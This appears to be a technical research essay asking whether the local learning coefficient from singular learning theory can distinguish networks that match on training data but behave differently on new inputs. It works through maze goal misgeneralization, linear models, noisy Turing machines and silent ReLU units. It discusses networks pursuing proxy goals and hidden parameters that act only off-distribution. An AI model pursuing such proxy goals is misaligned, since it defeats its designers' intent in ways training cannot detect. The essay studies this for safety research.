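# Off-distribution behavior and the local learning coefficient

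## Background: equal training loss, different behavior, and the learning coefficient

Neural networks that give the same answers on every training input can give different answers on new inputs. For example, suppose a simulated mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which is in the top-left corner of every training maze. One network steers the mouse to the cheese, while another steers it to the top-left corner and ignores the cheese. Both earn the full reward in every training maze. If the cheese is moved to the middle of the maze, the first network still steers the mouse to the cheese, but the second steers it to the empty corner.

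The maze comes from research on goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call "go to the corner" a proxy goal because it rewards much the same behavior as the intended goal in most training situations, but very different behavior in some new ones. They say that training in a given maze provides no signal against pursuing the proxy if every policy (rule for choosing moves) that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. In their setup the cheese is usually, but not always, in the corner, so a few training mazes do provide such a signal. In the limiting case, the cheese is always in one corner during training. Agents trained this way in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*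 (2021) kept heading for the corner after the cheese had moved.

Training scores cannot distinguish the two networks, but their parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) might. One way to compare them is the local learning coefficient, $\lambda$, which measures how tightly the training loss (the average penalty for wrong answers) constrains the parameters around a particular solution. People often read it as a count of the parameters a solution uses. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed over about two decades. The question is when networks that behave differently on new inputs also have different values of $\lambda$.

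The maze problem is an example of underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) defines a training procedure as underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. It found that such predictors can behave very differently in deployment, with examples from computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, clinical risk prediction and genomics. Held-out data don't reveal these differences because they come from the same source as the training data. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) treats this as true by definition, since training minimizes an error estimated on in-domain data and this objective does not determine performance on other data. The training distribution $q$ is the probability distribution that supplies the training inputs, and its support is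 the set of inputs that can occur under it. An off-distribution input, or new input, lies outside the support. (Many authors use "out of distribution" more loosely, for any shift in how often inputs occur.) A maze with the cheese in the middle is a new input in this strict sense.

### The claim under test

If several solutions fit the training data equally well, something other than the data must determine which one training produces. A popular answer is, roughly, that training favors simple solutions. On this account, a network with more complicated behavior on new inputs needs more parameters to produce it. The parameters a solution uses must stay near particular values, while unused ones can take almost any value. A complicated solution therefore occupies a smaller region of low loss than a simple one, so a learning process that favors large regions will tend to produce the simpler solution.

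People often use this reasoning in informal arguments about AI alignment to explain why networks mostly don't fit their data in absurd ways, even though countless such fits are possible. Parts of it also appear in research papers. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that a heuristic which satisfies the designers' specification on most training inputs can be much simpler than the intended behavior, "in the sense of using fewer effective parameters". They picture the simpler solution as a broad basin with a low coefficient, and worry that a preference for simplicity may therefore favor a misaligned solution. According to *Patterning* (2026), when solutions have equal loss, $\lambda$ measures a solution's complexity and determines which algorithm has the advantage in the Bayesian posterior, the distribution over parameter settings obtained by combining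 prior assumptions with data.

The claim has two steps. A theorem shows that, under certain conditions, a high coefficient leads to a small posterior weight. The other step, from complicated behavior on new inputs to a high coefficient, is an intuition about how networks store things, and it is more doubtful. The coefficient is a property of the training loss, which is an average over training inputs, so it isn't obvious why behavior on other inputs should be related to it.

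### The population loss

To see what could leave a trace, one needs the loss itself. Write $x$ for an input and $y$ for an answer. Let $q(y \mid x)$ be the true probability of each answer and $p(y \mid x, w)$ the probability that the network gives it when its parameters are $w$. The population loss is

$$K(w) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\, \sum_y q(y \mid x) \log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x, w)} \,\right].$$

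The sum inside the brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true answer probabilities and the predicted ones. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes it as a mean excess surprise, meaning how much more the answers surprise, on average, someone who believes the network's probabilities than someone who knows the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree. The outer average is over the whole training distribution, not a finite sample. If the network outputs a number and the true answers carry Gaussian noise of variance one, $K(w)$ is half the average squared difference between the network's output and the correct one.

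The maze fits this form when treated as a prediction task. The input is a picture of the maze with the mouse in it, and the answer is the move a perfect player would make. The loss is zero when the network's move probabilities match the perfect player's in every training maze, and both the cheese-seeking and the corner-seeking network can meet that condition. The parameter settings that meet it make up the zero-loss set. For a large network, this set is enormous and contains settings that produce very different behavior once the cheese moves.

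*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) uses the expected negative log-likelihood $L(w)$ instead of $K(w)$. It equals $K(w)$ plus a constant, the unpredictability of the answers themselves, which no parameter setting can reduce. The constant doesn't change the shape of the loss, so it doesn't affect the coefficient.

New inputs have probability zero under $q$, so they contribute nothing to the average. Hence $K$ is zero at both the cheese-seeking and the corner-seeking solutions, whatever they do with displaced cheese. The learning coefficient can still differ between them because it depends on the values of $K$ all around a solution, and these can be very different for two points of the zero-loss set. For example, one network may still make the right moves in the training mazes after large changes to many of its weights, while another may start making wrong moves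 after very small changes.

### Volume and the coefficient

The coefficient puts a number on that tolerance. Take a solution $w^*$ with zero loss, fix a small ball of parameters around it, and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of the settings in the ball whose loss is below $\varepsilon$. As the allowance $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so does the volume, and Watanabe found the general form of the shrinkage:

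$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\, \varepsilon^{\lambda} \left(\log \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient of $w^*$. The whole number $m$, the multiplicity, is often 1, in which case the logarithm drops out. A low $\lambda$ means that nearly optimal settings remain plentiful as the error allowance shrinks. Lau and colleagues also interpret $\lambda$ in terms of information. When $m = 1$, it is the number of extra bits needed to specify the solution after halving an already small error allowance.

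Sums of squares make the definition concrete. The mathematician Daniel Murfet uses them in an interview with Filan, in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. Suppose a model has ten parameters and its loss near the solution is

$$K(w) = w_1^2 + w_2^2 + \dots + w_{10}^2.$$

The settings with loss below $\varepsilon$ form a ten-dimensional ball of radius $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Its volume is proportional to $(\sqrt{\varepsilon})^{10} = \varepsilon^5$, so $\lambda = 5$.

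Now keep the ten parameters but let only eight of them enter the loss:

$$K(w) = w_1^2 + w_2^2 + \dots + w_8^2.$$

The first eight parameters must still lie within $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of zero, while $w_9$ and $w_{10}$ can take any value in the neighborhood. The volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^4$, so $\lambda = 4$. The solution now lies on a two-dimensional plane of equally good solutions. If $\varepsilon$ becomes a hundred times smaller, the volume falls by a factor of $10^{10}$ with ten squares and $10^8$ with eight.

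In these examples, each square is a constraint, an independent condition that the training loss imposes on the parameters, and each constraint adds 1/2 to the coefficient. A solution's degeneracy is the ways its parameters can change without raising the loss, and more degeneracy means a lower coefficient. $2\lambda$ therefore counts constraints, each of which may involve a combination of many weights. This is why $\lambda$ is read as a parameter count, but it does not measure the total number of parameters, which is ten in both models above.

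Free directions arise in networks for ordinary reasons. In Levine's example, a weight matrix has a column of zeros, so the next layer ignores one of its inputs and the weights that compute that input can change freely. Another example, from the interview with Filan, is that in networks of the common ReLU type, one can scale up the weights into a neuron and scale down the weights out of it by the same factor without changing the output. Murfet finds this second kind of symmetry fairly dull because it comes with the architecture. The interesting degeneracy differs between solutions because it reflects how each one does its task.

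The loss of a real network is rarely a plain sum of squares, so $2\lambda$ need not be a whole number. Lau and colleagues give the example $K = w_1^2 w_2^4$, for which $\lambda = 1/4$, half the contribution of a single ordinary constraint. Levine works through $K = a^2 b^2$, which is zero on two crossing lines, $a = 0$ and $b = 0$. At the crossing, $\lambda = 1/2$, the same as for one square in one variable, but $m = 2$, which adds a logarithmic factor to the volume. Changing either $a$ or $b$ alone from that point keeps the loss at zero, but changing both does not, so no simple count of free directions describes the point.

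Describing $\lambda$ in terms of broad and narrow basins is also a little imprecise. Multiplying the ten-square loss by 100 makes the basin steeper and narrower, but it changes only the constant $c$ and leaves $\lambda$ at 5. Unlike the parameter count, a network's learning coefficient depends on the data. Changing $q$ changes $K$, so the same parameters can have a different $\lambda$ under a different training distribution.

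### Free energy

The coefficient bears on which solution learning selects through a theorem of Watanabe's about Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner does not settle on one parameter setting. It starts with a prior $\varphi(w)$ over all settings and reweights each by how well it predicts the training examples. After $n$ examples, with average loss $L_n(w)$ on that sample, the weight of a region $U$ of parameter space is proportional to the integral of $e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)$ over $U$. The free energy $F_n(U)$ is minus the logarithm of this integral, so a region with lower free energy has more posterior weight. For a small region around a solution $w^*$, under certain technical conditions,

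$$F_n(U) = n\, L_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n + \text{terms of order } \log\log n \text{ or smaller}.$$

A rough argument shows why the volume exponent $\lambda$ appears here. After $n$ examples, a setting keeps most of its weight relative to $w^*$ if its loss is higher by less than about $1/n$, and almost none if its loss is higher by much more than that. The integral is therefore roughly $e^{-nL_n(w^*)}$ times the volume of settings with excess loss below $1/n$, which is of order $n^{-\lambda}$ by the definition of $\lambda$. Taking minus the logarithm gives the two main terms, $nL_n(w^*)$ and $\lambda \log n$.

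Suppose one solution is simpler and another is more accurate. The loss term grows in proportion to $n$ and the complexity term only in proportion to $\log n$, so the more accurate solution eventually has more posterior weight. For example, suppose the simpler solution's learning coefficient is lower by 1 and its loss is higher by 0.001 per example. Ignoring the smaller terms, it has more posterior weight until $n/\log n$ reaches 1,000, at about 9,100 examples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues warn that, for this reason, a posterior based on limited data can concentrate on a simplification of what the designers meant, even though the intended solution fits the data better.

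No such crossover occurs when the losses are equal. Two solutions in the zero-loss set assign the same probabilities to every training answer, so their loss terms cancel exactly, on the sample as well as on average, leaving the difference in coefficients. If one solution has $\lambda = 4$ and the other $\lambda = 5$, the posterior weight of the first relative to the second grows in proportion to $n$, apart from constants and powers of $\log n$. At 10,000 examples that is a factor of 10,000. As $n$ grows, the maze network with the lower coefficient therefore gets nearly all the weight the two networks share. The formula does not determine which network that is. As Levine points out, nothing in the theory guarantees that the selected solution implements the intended behavior rather than a shortcut that matches it on the training distribution.

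The smallest coefficient in the zero-loss set, $\lambda$, also governs how well Bayesian predictions generalize. Their expected error on fresh data from the training distribution $q$ is about $\lambda/n$, so a lower coefficient goes with better generalization on that distribution. The result does not apply to mazes where the cheese has moved, because those mazes are not drawn from $q$.

All of this concerns Bayesian learning, which weighs whole regions of parameter settings against each other. Engineers instead train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which starts from one random setting and adjusts it in small noisy steps that tend to reduce the loss. Murfet told Filan that the step from the Bayesian theory to gradient descent has no rigorous justification yet, and Levine lists the connection as an open problem. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*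 (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the theory for agents that learn from rewards, rather than for prediction tasks. Its theorem replaces the loss with regret (the shortfall from the best achievable reward), but it still describes a Bayesian posterior.

### Where behavior on new inputs comes from

Whether $\lambda$ reflects a difference in behavior on new inputs depends on what inside the network causes the difference. The claim under test assumes that such behavior always uses parameters. There are three cases to distinguish, and the maze has an example of each.

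A network may contain structure that acts only on new inputs. For example, a corner-seeking network could have an extra block of weights that does nothing in the training mazes, where the cheese is in the corner, but makes the mouse run in circles when the cheese is anywhere else. The block uses parameters, perhaps a great many, and has a complex effect in the new mazes.

In other networks, the structure that produces the new behavior is also used on training inputs. A cheese-seeking network that locates the cheese and plans a route to it does so in every maze, including the training mazes, where going to a fixed destination would have worked equally well. Damage to its cheese detector would disrupt its moves in the training mazes as well as in mazes where the cheese has moved. The two maze networks then differ in implementation, meaning how their parameters compute the outputs, even on training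 inputs, where their outputs agree.

Behavior on new inputs can also be a by-product of computation that the training inputs already require. For example, the corner-seeking mouse walks past cheese in the middle of the maze. An observer might describe this as a separate habit of ignoring visible food, but the network needs no additional weights for it, because the route to the corner leads past the cheese.

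## Parameters that act only on new inputs

The first of the three cases is the block of weights that makes the mouse run in circles when the cheese has moved. The population loss $K$ is an average over training inputs, so small changes to these weights do not change $K$ as long as the block still does nothing in the training mazes. The network's learning coefficient $\lambda$ is the same as it would be without the block, however large the block is and however elaborate its effect in the new mazes.

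To see this in general, let $k(x, w)$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted answers at a single input $x$, so that $K(w) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[k(x, w)]$. Suppose the parameters split into $w = (u, v)$, where small changes to $v$ affect the network's answers only on inputs outside the support of $q$. Near the solution, $K$ then depends only on $u$, so the settings with loss below $\varepsilon$ are the values of $u$ that keep the loss below $\varepsilon$, each combined with every nearby value of $v$. Their volume is the volume for $u$ alone times a constant, which doesn't change the exponent.

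### A linear example

A model with two parameters shows how much freedom this leaves. Let

$$f(x) = a x_1 + b x_2,$$

and suppose that $x_2 = 0$ in every training input. The correct answer is $a^* x_1$ plus Gaussian noise of variance one, so the loss is half the average squared error:

$$K(a, b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}[x_1^2]\,(a - a^*)^2.$$

The loss does not depend on $b$. In a small square around any solution, the settings with loss below $\varepsilon$ form a strip that runs the full length of the square and has width proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$ for every value of $b$.

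When $x_2$ is nonzero, the output depends on $b$. If $a^* = 2$, the output at the new input $(1, 1)$ is 2 when $b = 0$, 102 when $b = 100$ and 0 when $b = -2$. These networks differ only in $b$, and $\lambda$ is the same for all of them. More complicated behavior on new inputs wouldn't raise $\lambda$ either. It stays at 1/2 if we replace $b x_2$ with $x_2\, h(x, v)$, where $h$ is a large network with its own parameters $v$.

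If the prior treats $a$ and $b$ as independent, a Bayesian learner's posterior for $b$ equals its prior after any number of examples, because the probability of the training answers doesn't depend on $b$. Plain gradient descent doesn't change $b$ either, because the derivative of the training loss with respect to $b$ is always zero. The behavior at $(1, 1)$ therefore depends on the prior for $b$ in the first case and on the initial value of $b$ in the second.

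### Only the support matters

Lau and colleagues note that the local learning coefficient depends on the data distribution. At a solution with zero loss, the distribution affects the coefficient only through which inputs can occur, not how often they occur.

Suppose two training distributions $q$ and $q'$ have the same support and the same correct answers, and that the ratio of their probabilities stays within bounds, so that $c\, q(x) \le q'(x) \le C\, q(x)$ for some positive constants $c$ and $C$. Since $k(x, w)$ is never negative, averaging it under each distribution gives

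$$c\, K(w) \le K'(w) \le C\, K(w).$$

The two losses therefore have the same zero-loss set. Moreover, every setting with $K < \varepsilon / C$ has $K' < \varepsilon$, and every setting with $K' < \varepsilon$ has $K < \varepsilon / c$. In terms of volumes,

$$V(\varepsilon / C) \le V'(\varepsilon) \le V(\varepsilon / c).$$

Dividing $\varepsilon$ by a constant changes $\varepsilon^{\lambda} (\log 1/\varepsilon)^{m-1}$ only by a constant factor in the limit. Both outer volumes shrink at that rate, so $V'$ does too. Therefore $\lambda$ and the multiplicity $m$ are the same under both distributions.

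For example, the cheese-seeking network plays perfectly wherever the cheese is. Its coefficient is the same whether the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of training mazes or in half of them. If the cheese is always in the corner, the support is smaller, and the coefficient may be lower. It can't be higher, because dropping inputs only removes terms from the average.

The proof requires a solution with zero loss. Suppose a model outputs the same number $a$ for every input, while the correct answer is 0 on one input and 1 on another. The best $a$ is the frequency of the second input, so changing the frequencies changes the solution.

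The result also requires bounds on the ratio of the two input densities. These always exist when there are finitely many possible inputs, but may not when there are infinitely many. Suppose the model outputs $\max(0, w^2 - x)$, the correct answer is always 0, and $x$ lies between 0 and 1. If $x$ is uniform, $K = w^6/6$ and $\lambda = 1/6$ at $w = 0$. If $x$ instead has density $2x$, inputs near zero are much rarer, so $K = w^8/12$ and $\lambda = 1/8$. The two densities have the same support, but their ratio goes to zero as $x$ approaches zero, and only inputs with $x < w^2$ contribute to $K$.

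Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, proved more generally that if a loss lies between two constant multiples of a sum of squares $f_1(w)^2 + \dots + f_k(w)^2$, with analytic functions $f_i$, then the coefficient depends only on the ideal the $f_i$ generate. This ideal is the set of all combinations $h_1 f_1 + \dots + h_k f_k$ with analytic $h_i$. For a model with finitely many inputs and answers, all of positive probability, the $f_i$ can be the differences between predicted and true probabilities, $p(y \mid x, w) - q(y \mid x)$. The training distribution then gives one equation $f_i = 0$ for each training input and answer, and a new input adds no equation.

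### Rare inputs

It seems odd that an input which occurs once in a billion draws should count as much as a common one, while an input which never occurs counts for nothing. To see what happens in between, suppose that inputs involving $b$ occur with a small probability $p$. Leaving out constant factors, the loss is

$$K(a, b) = (a - a^*)^2 + p\,(b - b^*)^2.$$

For any $p > 0$, the settings with loss below $\varepsilon$ fill an ellipse that extends $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ in the $a$ direction and $\sqrt{\varepsilon / p}$ in the $b$ direction. Its area is $\pi \varepsilon / \sqrt{p}$, so $\lambda = 1$ however small $p$ is. At $p = 0$ the ellipse becomes a strip, and $\lambda$ drops to 1/2.

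The jump is a feature of the limit $\varepsilon \to 0$. After $n$ examples, the posterior keeps settings whose excess loss is below about $1/n$, so the relevant ellipse extends about $1/\sqrt{np}$ in the $b$ direction. Suppose the prior already confines $b$ to within about 1 of $b^*$. As long as $np$ is well below 1, the ellipse is longer than this range and doesn't constrain $b$ any further. The free energy, apart from the loss term and constants, is about

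$$\tfrac{1}{2} \log n + \tfrac{1}{2} \log(1 + np).$$

Let $p$ be one in a million. At $n = 10{,}000$, the second term is 0.005, negligible next to the first term of 4.6. Since $np = 0.01$, about 99% of samples of this size contain no rare input, and in those samples the training loss doesn't depend on $b$. The second term is about 0.35 at a million examples and 2.3 at 100 million, after which it grows like $\tfrac{1}{2} \log n$, as expected for a second constraint.

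So $\lambda = 1$ is correct for this model, but it describes a regime that training may never reach. With 10,000 examples, $\lambda \log n$ is 9.2, twice the actual complexity term. In practice, whether $np$ is above or below 1 matters more here than whether an input is in the support. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues more broadly that finite-size effects and high dimensionality limit how far singular learning theory applies to real networks.

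### Noisy Turing machines

In the linear model, it is obvious which parameter acts on which inputs. Computer programs are similar, because a program may run some of its instructions only on certain inputs. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2026) builds on earlier work by Murfet and others that applied the learning coefficient to programs written as Turing machines.

A Turing machine has an internal state, a table of instructions, and a head that reads one symbol at a time from a tape. The table has a row for each combination of symbol and state. Each row has three entries: the symbol to write, the next state, and the direction to move the head (left, right or not at all). Murfet and Troiani let each entry be a probability distribution over its possible values, because a discrete table has no neighborhood whose volume could be measured. Each wrong value that an entry could take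 has a continuous parameter $w_i$, the probability of that error. An ordinary Turing machine is the point where all these probabilities are zero.

A second machine simulates the noisy one. Whenever the simulation needs an entry, it draws a fresh, independent sample from that entry's distribution, so an error may occur at one point in a run and not at another. The training data are input strings with the correct final state, accept or reject. To keep all probabilities above zero, Murfet and Troiani also mix a small fixed chance of error into the answers. They then show that near a machine with zero loss, $K$ lies between constant multiples of a simpler function,

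$$H(w) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[ P(\text{wrong answer on } x \mid w)^2 \right].$$

By the same squeezing argument as before, $H$ and $K$ have the same $\lambda$.

For small error probabilities, the chance of a wrong answer on $x$ is approximately $\sum_i g_i(x)\, w_i$. Murfet and Troiani call $g_i$ an influence function. It is the number of points in the run on $x$ at which a single error of kind $i$ would make the final answer wrong. Squaring the sum and averaging over $x$ gives

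$$H(w) \approx \sum_{i,j} \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[ g_i(x)\, g_j(x) \right] w_i w_j.$$

Each element of the Hessian of $H$, its matrix of second derivatives, is therefore twice the average of the product of two influence functions over the training inputs. If a parameter has an effect only on inputs outside the support, its influence is zero on every training input, so its row and column of the Hessian are zero.

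### A machine that detects an A

Murfet and Troiani work through the example of a machine that accepts a string of As and Bs if it contains an A. The machine starts in the reject state, with its head on the first symbol. It always writes back the symbol it reads, so each row of the table below shows only the other two entries.

| Row (symbol read, state) | Next state | Movement of the head |
|---|---|---|
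| blank, reject | remains in reject | none |
| blank, accept | remains in accept | none |
| A, reject | changes to accept | none |
| A, accept | remains in accept | none |
| B, reject | remains in reject | one square to the right |
| B, accept | remains in accept | none |

The machine moves right past Bs until it reads an A, then goes into the accept state and stays where it is. Each row allows five errors (two wrong symbols, one wrong state and two wrong directions), which makes 30 parameters. Murfet and Troiani run the machine for two steps on the strings A, B, AB, BA, AA and BB. Only six of the 30 errors can change the answer on any of these strings when they occur on their own.

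| Row | Error | Strings on which it can change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| blank, reject | goes into accept | B |
| A, reject | stays in reject | BA |
| A, accept | goes into reject | A, AB, AA |
| B, reject | goes into accept | B, BA, BB |
| B, reject | head stays | BA |
| B, reject | head moves left | BA |

Three of these errors matter only on BA, so to second order $H$ depends on them only through a weighted sum of their probabilities. $H$ therefore curves upward in only four of the 30 directions.

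Some of the remaining 24 errors are harmless because they are in rows the machine never reaches. It enters the accept state only when it reads an A, and it then stays on that A, so it never reads a blank or a B in the accept state. The entries in those two rows don't affect its behavior on strings of any length, as long as the rest of the table is intact.

Other entries have no influence in training because the machine never uses them on the training strings. Suppose the training data contained only A, AB and AA. The machine would then go into the accept state at the first step every time. Of the six errors in the table, only the one in the (A, accept) row would still affect the training answers. The (B, reject) row would have no influence on them, just like the unreachable rows, but it would determine what the machine does with every string that starts with B, such as B and BA. The Hessian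 is zero for both kinds of entry, so it can't be used to tell which ones will matter on new strings.

A parameter with a zero in the Hessian can still affect the loss, however, because the Hessian counts only single errors. Murfet and Troiani give an example with the input A. One error makes the machine write a B over the A as it enters the accept state, so it then uses the otherwise unreachable (B, accept) row. A second error in that row sends the machine back to reject. The loss therefore depends on the entries of unreachable rows only in combination with other errors, and this dependence is related to error correction.

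### Removing one string

If we remove BA from the training strings in this example, a machine that accepts strings containing an A and one that accepts strings starting with an A agree on the five remaining strings. Both accept A, AB and AA and reject B and BB. Among two-letter strings, they disagree only on BA, which is now a new input.

The machine above implements "contains an A". Changing one entry turns it into a machine for "starts with an A". After reading a B in the reject state, the head now stays put instead of moving right. If the first symbol is a B, the new machine reads it over and over and never accepts.

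Every mixture of the two machines also has zero loss. Let $s$ be the probability that the head stays, so $s = 0$ gives the contains-an-A machine and $s = 1$ gives the starts-with-an-A machine. On A, AB and AA, the machine accepts at the first step without using the entry. On BB, the head reads a B at the second step whether or not it has moved. On B, it reads a blank if it has moved and a B if it has stayed, and both rows lead to reject.

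At the second step, the simulating machine compares the current symbol with each of the six rows in turn and samples a new direction for each comparison. Two rows may therefore match, in which case the machine uses the later one, or none may match, in which case the state doesn't change. The machine always rejects B and BB. It accepts BA only if the head has moved in the comparison with the (A, reject) row and again in the comparison with the (B, reject) row. The probability of acceptance is $(1 - s)^2$, which falls from 1 to 0 along the line between the machines and is 1/4 at the midpoint. The training loss is zero along the whole line.

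A line of zero-loss points doesn't guarantee equal coefficients, because $\lambda$ also depends on how the loss behaves just off the line. Single errors suggest that the coefficients differ, since on the five remaining strings three kinds of error affect the contains-an-A machine but only two affect the starts-with-an-A machine. On the string B, the contains-an-A machine steps onto a blank, so it needs the correct next state in the (blank, reject) row, whereas the starts-with-an-A machine never reads a blank.

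Counting combinations of errors as well removes the difference. The strings that start with an A constrain both machines in the same way, through other entries, so only B and BB need attention. Let $e_1$ be the probability that the (blank, reject) row wrongly goes into accept, $e_2$ the probability that the (B, reject) row does, and $e_3$ the probability that the (B, reject) row writes an A. Near the contains-an-A machine, the chance of a wrong answer on B or BB is, up to constant factors,

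$$e_1 + e_2 + e_3 s.$$

Probabilities can't be negative, so each term must be below about $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for the loss to be below $\varepsilon$. The first two terms each contribute a factor of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ to the volume, and the product $e_3 s$ contributes a factor of $\sqrt{\varepsilon} \log(1/\varepsilon)$. The volume is therefore of order $\varepsilon^{3/2} \log(1/\varepsilon)$.

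Near the starts-with-an-A machine, let $r$ be the sum of three small probabilities: that the head moves right, that it moves left, and that the row writes a blank. The chance of a wrong answer is now, again up to constant factors,

$$e_2 + e_3^2 + e_3 r + e_1 r^2.$$

When $r$ is tiny, $e_1$ is free and $e_3$ only has to be below about $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. But $r$ is a sum of three probabilities, so few settings make it that small. Integrating over $r$ again gives a volume of order $\varepsilon^{3/2} \log(1/\varepsilon)$. At the mixtures in between, the volume is of order $\varepsilon^{3/2}$. The strings B and BB thus contribute 3/2 to $\lambda$ everywhere on the line. The two machines therefore have the same coefficient, so it can't be used to tell which rule the machine will apply to BA.

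Leaving out BA frees fewer entries than the table of single errors suggests. Without it, the next-state entry in the (A, reject) row has no single-error influence either, but it isn't free like the direction entry. Changing the direction entry alone, by any amount, leaves the loss at zero, whereas two errors in the next-state entry during the same run can turn the answer on A into reject.

### Silent units

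In many neural networks, each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) defines a unit as inactive if it outputs zero on the entire training set. The paper notes that the incoming weights of an inactive unit get zero gradient, which makes it hard for the unit to recover during training.

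Consider a network with a single such unit,

$$f(x) = a x + c \max(0,\, g x + h),$$

where the training inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the correct answer is $a^* x$. Let $g = 1$ and $h = -2$. On the training inputs, $gx + h$ lies between $-2$ and $-1$, so the unit is silent with a margin of at least 1. It stays silent for all values with $h < 0$ and $g + h < 0$, and as long as it is silent, the outgoing weight $c$ can take any value. The parameters $g$, $h$ and $c$ thus range over an open region without affecting the loss, and $\lambda = 1/2$, which comes from $a$ alone. At the new input $x = 3$, the unit adds $c$ to the output. With $c = 0$ the network continues its straight line, and with $c = 1000$ it jumps far away from it.

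The same reasoning applies to a unit with many inputs. Suppose that on every training input its sum is at most $-\delta$ and its input vector has length at most $R$. Changing the incoming weights by a vector shorter than $\delta / (2R)$, and the bias by less than $\delta / 2$, can't raise the sum to zero on any of those inputs, so the unit adds nothing to $\lambda$. A thousand such units also add nothing, but together they can give a network almost any behavior on new inputs. The block that makes the mouse run in circles could consist of units like these.

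*Landscape analysis for shallow neural networks* (2021) distinguishes inactive units, which stay inactive after any small change, from semi-inactive units, which have no margin. A semi-inactive unit's sum just reaches zero at one point, so a small change may switch it on. Lowering its bias slightly gives it a margin, so its current setting borders an open region of settings where it is silent. Those settings take up a fixed share of any small neighborhood, so the unit still adds nothing to $\lambda$, although some small changes to it raise the loss.

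Watanabe's theory assumes that the loss is an analytic function of the parameters, but ReLU has a kink at zero. The kink causes no trouble if no unit's sum is exactly zero on any training input. For a fixed, finite set of inputs, *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) identifies open pieces of parameter space on which a ReLU network's outputs are analytic functions of the parameters, and a network that meets this condition lies inside one of them. Smooth alternatives to ReLU avoid the kink, but their units usually have a small nonzero output where a ReLU unit would output zero.

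Silent units are one reason you can infer little about a network's coefficient from its parameter count. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) write in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* that many of a network's parameters take no part in the computation it implements.

Bushnaq points out that such parameters are not free in every sense in the comments on Goodfire's *From SLT to AIT*, which tries to bound the errors of Bayesian learning on inputs from any source, not just the training distribution. The bound depends on the volume of parameter settings that match a good predictor on all possible inputs, whereas the learning coefficient depends on the volume of those that do well on average over $q$. In the linear example, the first volume depends on $b$. To match the output to within $\eta$ whenever $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between $-1$ and 1, the absolute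 errors in $a$ and $b$ must add up to at most $\eta$. The area of such settings is $2\eta^2$, whereas matching on the training inputs alone constrains only $a$ and leaves an area proportional to $\eta$.

Bushnaq wanted to show that Bayesian learning on some networks is nearly equivalent to Bayesian learning over short computer programs. The idea was to store each bit of a program in one of a transformer's ReLU units. A short program leaves many units unused, and a very negative bias keeps each of these inactive for almost any values of its other weights. But those weights must still be small enough not to overwhelm the bias, and Bushnaq concludes that "this isn't enough freedom". The proof would need unused weights and biases that can take any value in the prior's range.

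An open region is enough for $\lambda$, however small a share of the range it covers. Suppose $g$ and $h$ in the example above are uniform between $-1$ and 1. The unit is then silent on the training inputs for 3/8 of the possible settings. Restricting a unit to those settings takes about 1.4 bits, regardless of $n$.

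## When two implementations differ on the training inputs themselves

Changes to the cheese-seeking network's detector can raise its training loss, whereas the corner-seeking network has no detector to constrain. Two solutions with identical training outputs can have different values of $\lambda$ because of how they compute those outputs, but only if the training loss constrains their parameters differently. Counting the weights each solution uses is a poor way to check this.

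Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, considers a network with one unit and two weights, $a$ and $b$. The unit multiplies its input by $a$, raises the result to a power and multiplies that by $b$. With the power 2, the output is $f(x) = b\,(ax)^2$. If the correct answer is always 0, then $a = 1$, $b = 0$ is one solution and $a = 0$, $b = 1$ is another. Both output 0 on every possible input, so no test of behavior can distinguish them.

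The loss is proportional to $a^4 b^2$. Near the solution with $b = 0$, it behaves like $b^2$, which confines $b$ to a range of about $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. Near the solution with $a = 0$, it behaves like $a^4$, which confines $a$ to a wider range of about $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda = 1/4$. After 10,000 examples, this difference favors the network with $a = 0$ by a factor of 10, apart from constants.

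### Bounds from curvature and dimension

Calculating $\lambda$ exactly can be hard, but there are simple bounds on it. The rank of the Hessian is the number of independent directions in which the loss curves upward at the solution. The codimension of the zero-loss set is the number of parameters minus the dimension of the set near the solution. (If pieces of different dimension meet there, the largest dimension counts.) Then

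$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{rank} \;\le\; \lambda \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{codimension}.$$

Bushnaq and colleagues point out the lower bound. In suitable coordinates, the loss near a solution is a sum of $r$ squares, where $r$ is the rank, plus a nonnegative function of the other parameters. Wherever the loss is below $\varepsilon$, each of the $r$ coordinates in the sum is within $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of zero, so the volume of that region is at most of order $\varepsilon^{r/2}$.

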